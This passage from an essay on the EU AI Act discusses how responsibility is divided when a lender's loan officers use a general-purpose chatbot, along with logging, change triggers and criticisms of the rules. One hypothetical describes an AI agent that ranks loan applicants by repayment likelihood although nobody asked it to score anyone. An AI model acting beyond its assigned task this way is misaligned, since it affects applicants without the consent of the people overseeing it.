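The two schemes can apply to the same product. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of the model and the provider of the system may be different companies, each with its own duties. For the loan officer's chatbot, the developer documents and tests the model, the chatbot company or the lender is responsible for the system, and the lender explains the refusal. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties among these companies by principles such as control and foreseeability. On that basis, the lender should record how its officers use the chatbot's answers, because the developer can't see which answers led to refusals.

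Suppose the lender also trains the model further on 5,000 of its old loan files. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified *model* only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The lender would use a tiny fraction of that, but it would still become the provider of a high-risk *system* because it has adapted the chatbot to assess credit.

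Capability-based duties do little for the refused applicant, but they let regulators deal directly with developers when something goes wrong, whatever the model was meant for. Uuk reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Two opposite criticisms

Some critics doubt that general-purpose systems can be classified by purpose at all. CERRE notes that authorities usually judge a change of use against the original conformity assessment, and most general chatbots have never had one. The problem is greater with AI agents. If the lender gives an agent access to its loan files and asks it to clear the backlog, the agent might sort the applications by how likely each person is to repay, although nobody asked it to score anyone. CERRE argues that Article 25 isn't well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.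 CERRE's members include Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in these rules, but the paper presents its conclusions as the author's own.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This only partly answers the criticism, because it assumes that someone has such a purpose. A better answer is that the lender chose both the task and the files, and ranking applicants is an obvious way to clear a backlog. The lender can therefore fairly be held responsible for the ranking even if it didn't intend it. The criticism is also weaker for explanations than for testing, because a lender always knows when it has refused someone a loan, even though a provider may not know what an agent will do next year.

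Others think the rules for high-risk systems are already too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains of overregulation, considers the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time. But in the abstract for the University of Oslo's *The EU draft AI Act* (2022), the drawbacks she listed included loopholes in the conformity assessment and poor safeguards for the people affected, as well as requirements that are difficult to meet.

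The European Parliament responds that the amendments help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. On the wider debate, Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different systems. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others, and that the EU can fix this with tools the Act already contains. In lending, a firm with five employees that sells an additive model with three inputs must run a quality management system and write extensive documentation, although a clerk could check the model's calculations by hand. The officer's use of the chatbot, however, may go unnoticed for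 years. Lighter paperwork for very simple models would help the firm without depriving applicants of an explanation, but the lender would still have to detect the chatbot use itself.

### Noticing that the use has changed

The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs of high-risk systems. A lender that regards its chatbot as a writing aid has no such duty, and may refuse dozens of people before it realises that it needs the logs. It should therefore record from the beginning, for each task, which team used the chatbot, what they asked for, whether the answer was about a particular person, and whether it contributed to a decision.

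Suppose the loan team's log shows the following.

| Task | Requests in January | Requests in June |
|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 380 | 290 |
| Summarising bank statements | 20 | 150 |
| Judging an applicant | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 500 |

The breakdown shows that the team has started using the chatbot to assess credit. The 25% rise in the total would not have worried anyone on its own. Prompts can contain entire bank statements, so the lender should restrict access to them and delete most after a while, but it needs to keep those that contributed to a decision for as long as an applicant could challenge that decision.

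The lender could prevent some of this by blocking uploads of loan files to the chatbot, or by setting it up to decline questions about creditworthiness. A ban on its own might lead officers to use private accounts on their phones, where the lender has no logs. Giving them an approved tool for the tedious part of the job, such as finding missed payments, would probably work better.

The lender also needs to decide in advance which changes will make it stop and classify the system again. Some of them may not involve its own staff. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the model underneath a recruiting tool. In another, a hospital's risk score gets a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A separate alarm system on the wards uses that score to set its thresholds, so it may start missing patients even though nobody has touched it. Reasonable triggers for the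 lender would be:

- The output changes from information about an applicant to a judgement, score or ranking.
- Staff use the system for a new decision or a new group of people, such as tenants.
- The system gets a new kind of data, or an agent gets access to the loan files.
- The vendor replaces the model, or the lender changes its cut-off.
- Officers almost never depart from the output.

A trigger means that a named person must find out how staff are using the system and compare this with its documented purpose. It doesn't mean that the lender has become a provider or broken the law. The triggers have to be specific enough to check, like the tests that Buscemi and colleagues derive from the Act. For example, "Do not use the chatbot for credit decisions" is difficult to monitor, but software can check whether any prompt contains a loan application number.

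If the lender finds that officers have been asking the chatbot about applicants, it also has to review any decisions already made after such requests. In the example, an officer should reassess everyone refused after one of the 60 requests in June, without looking at the chatbot's answer. Those applicants have no way of knowing that an officer asked a chatbot about them, so they are unlikely to ask for a review.
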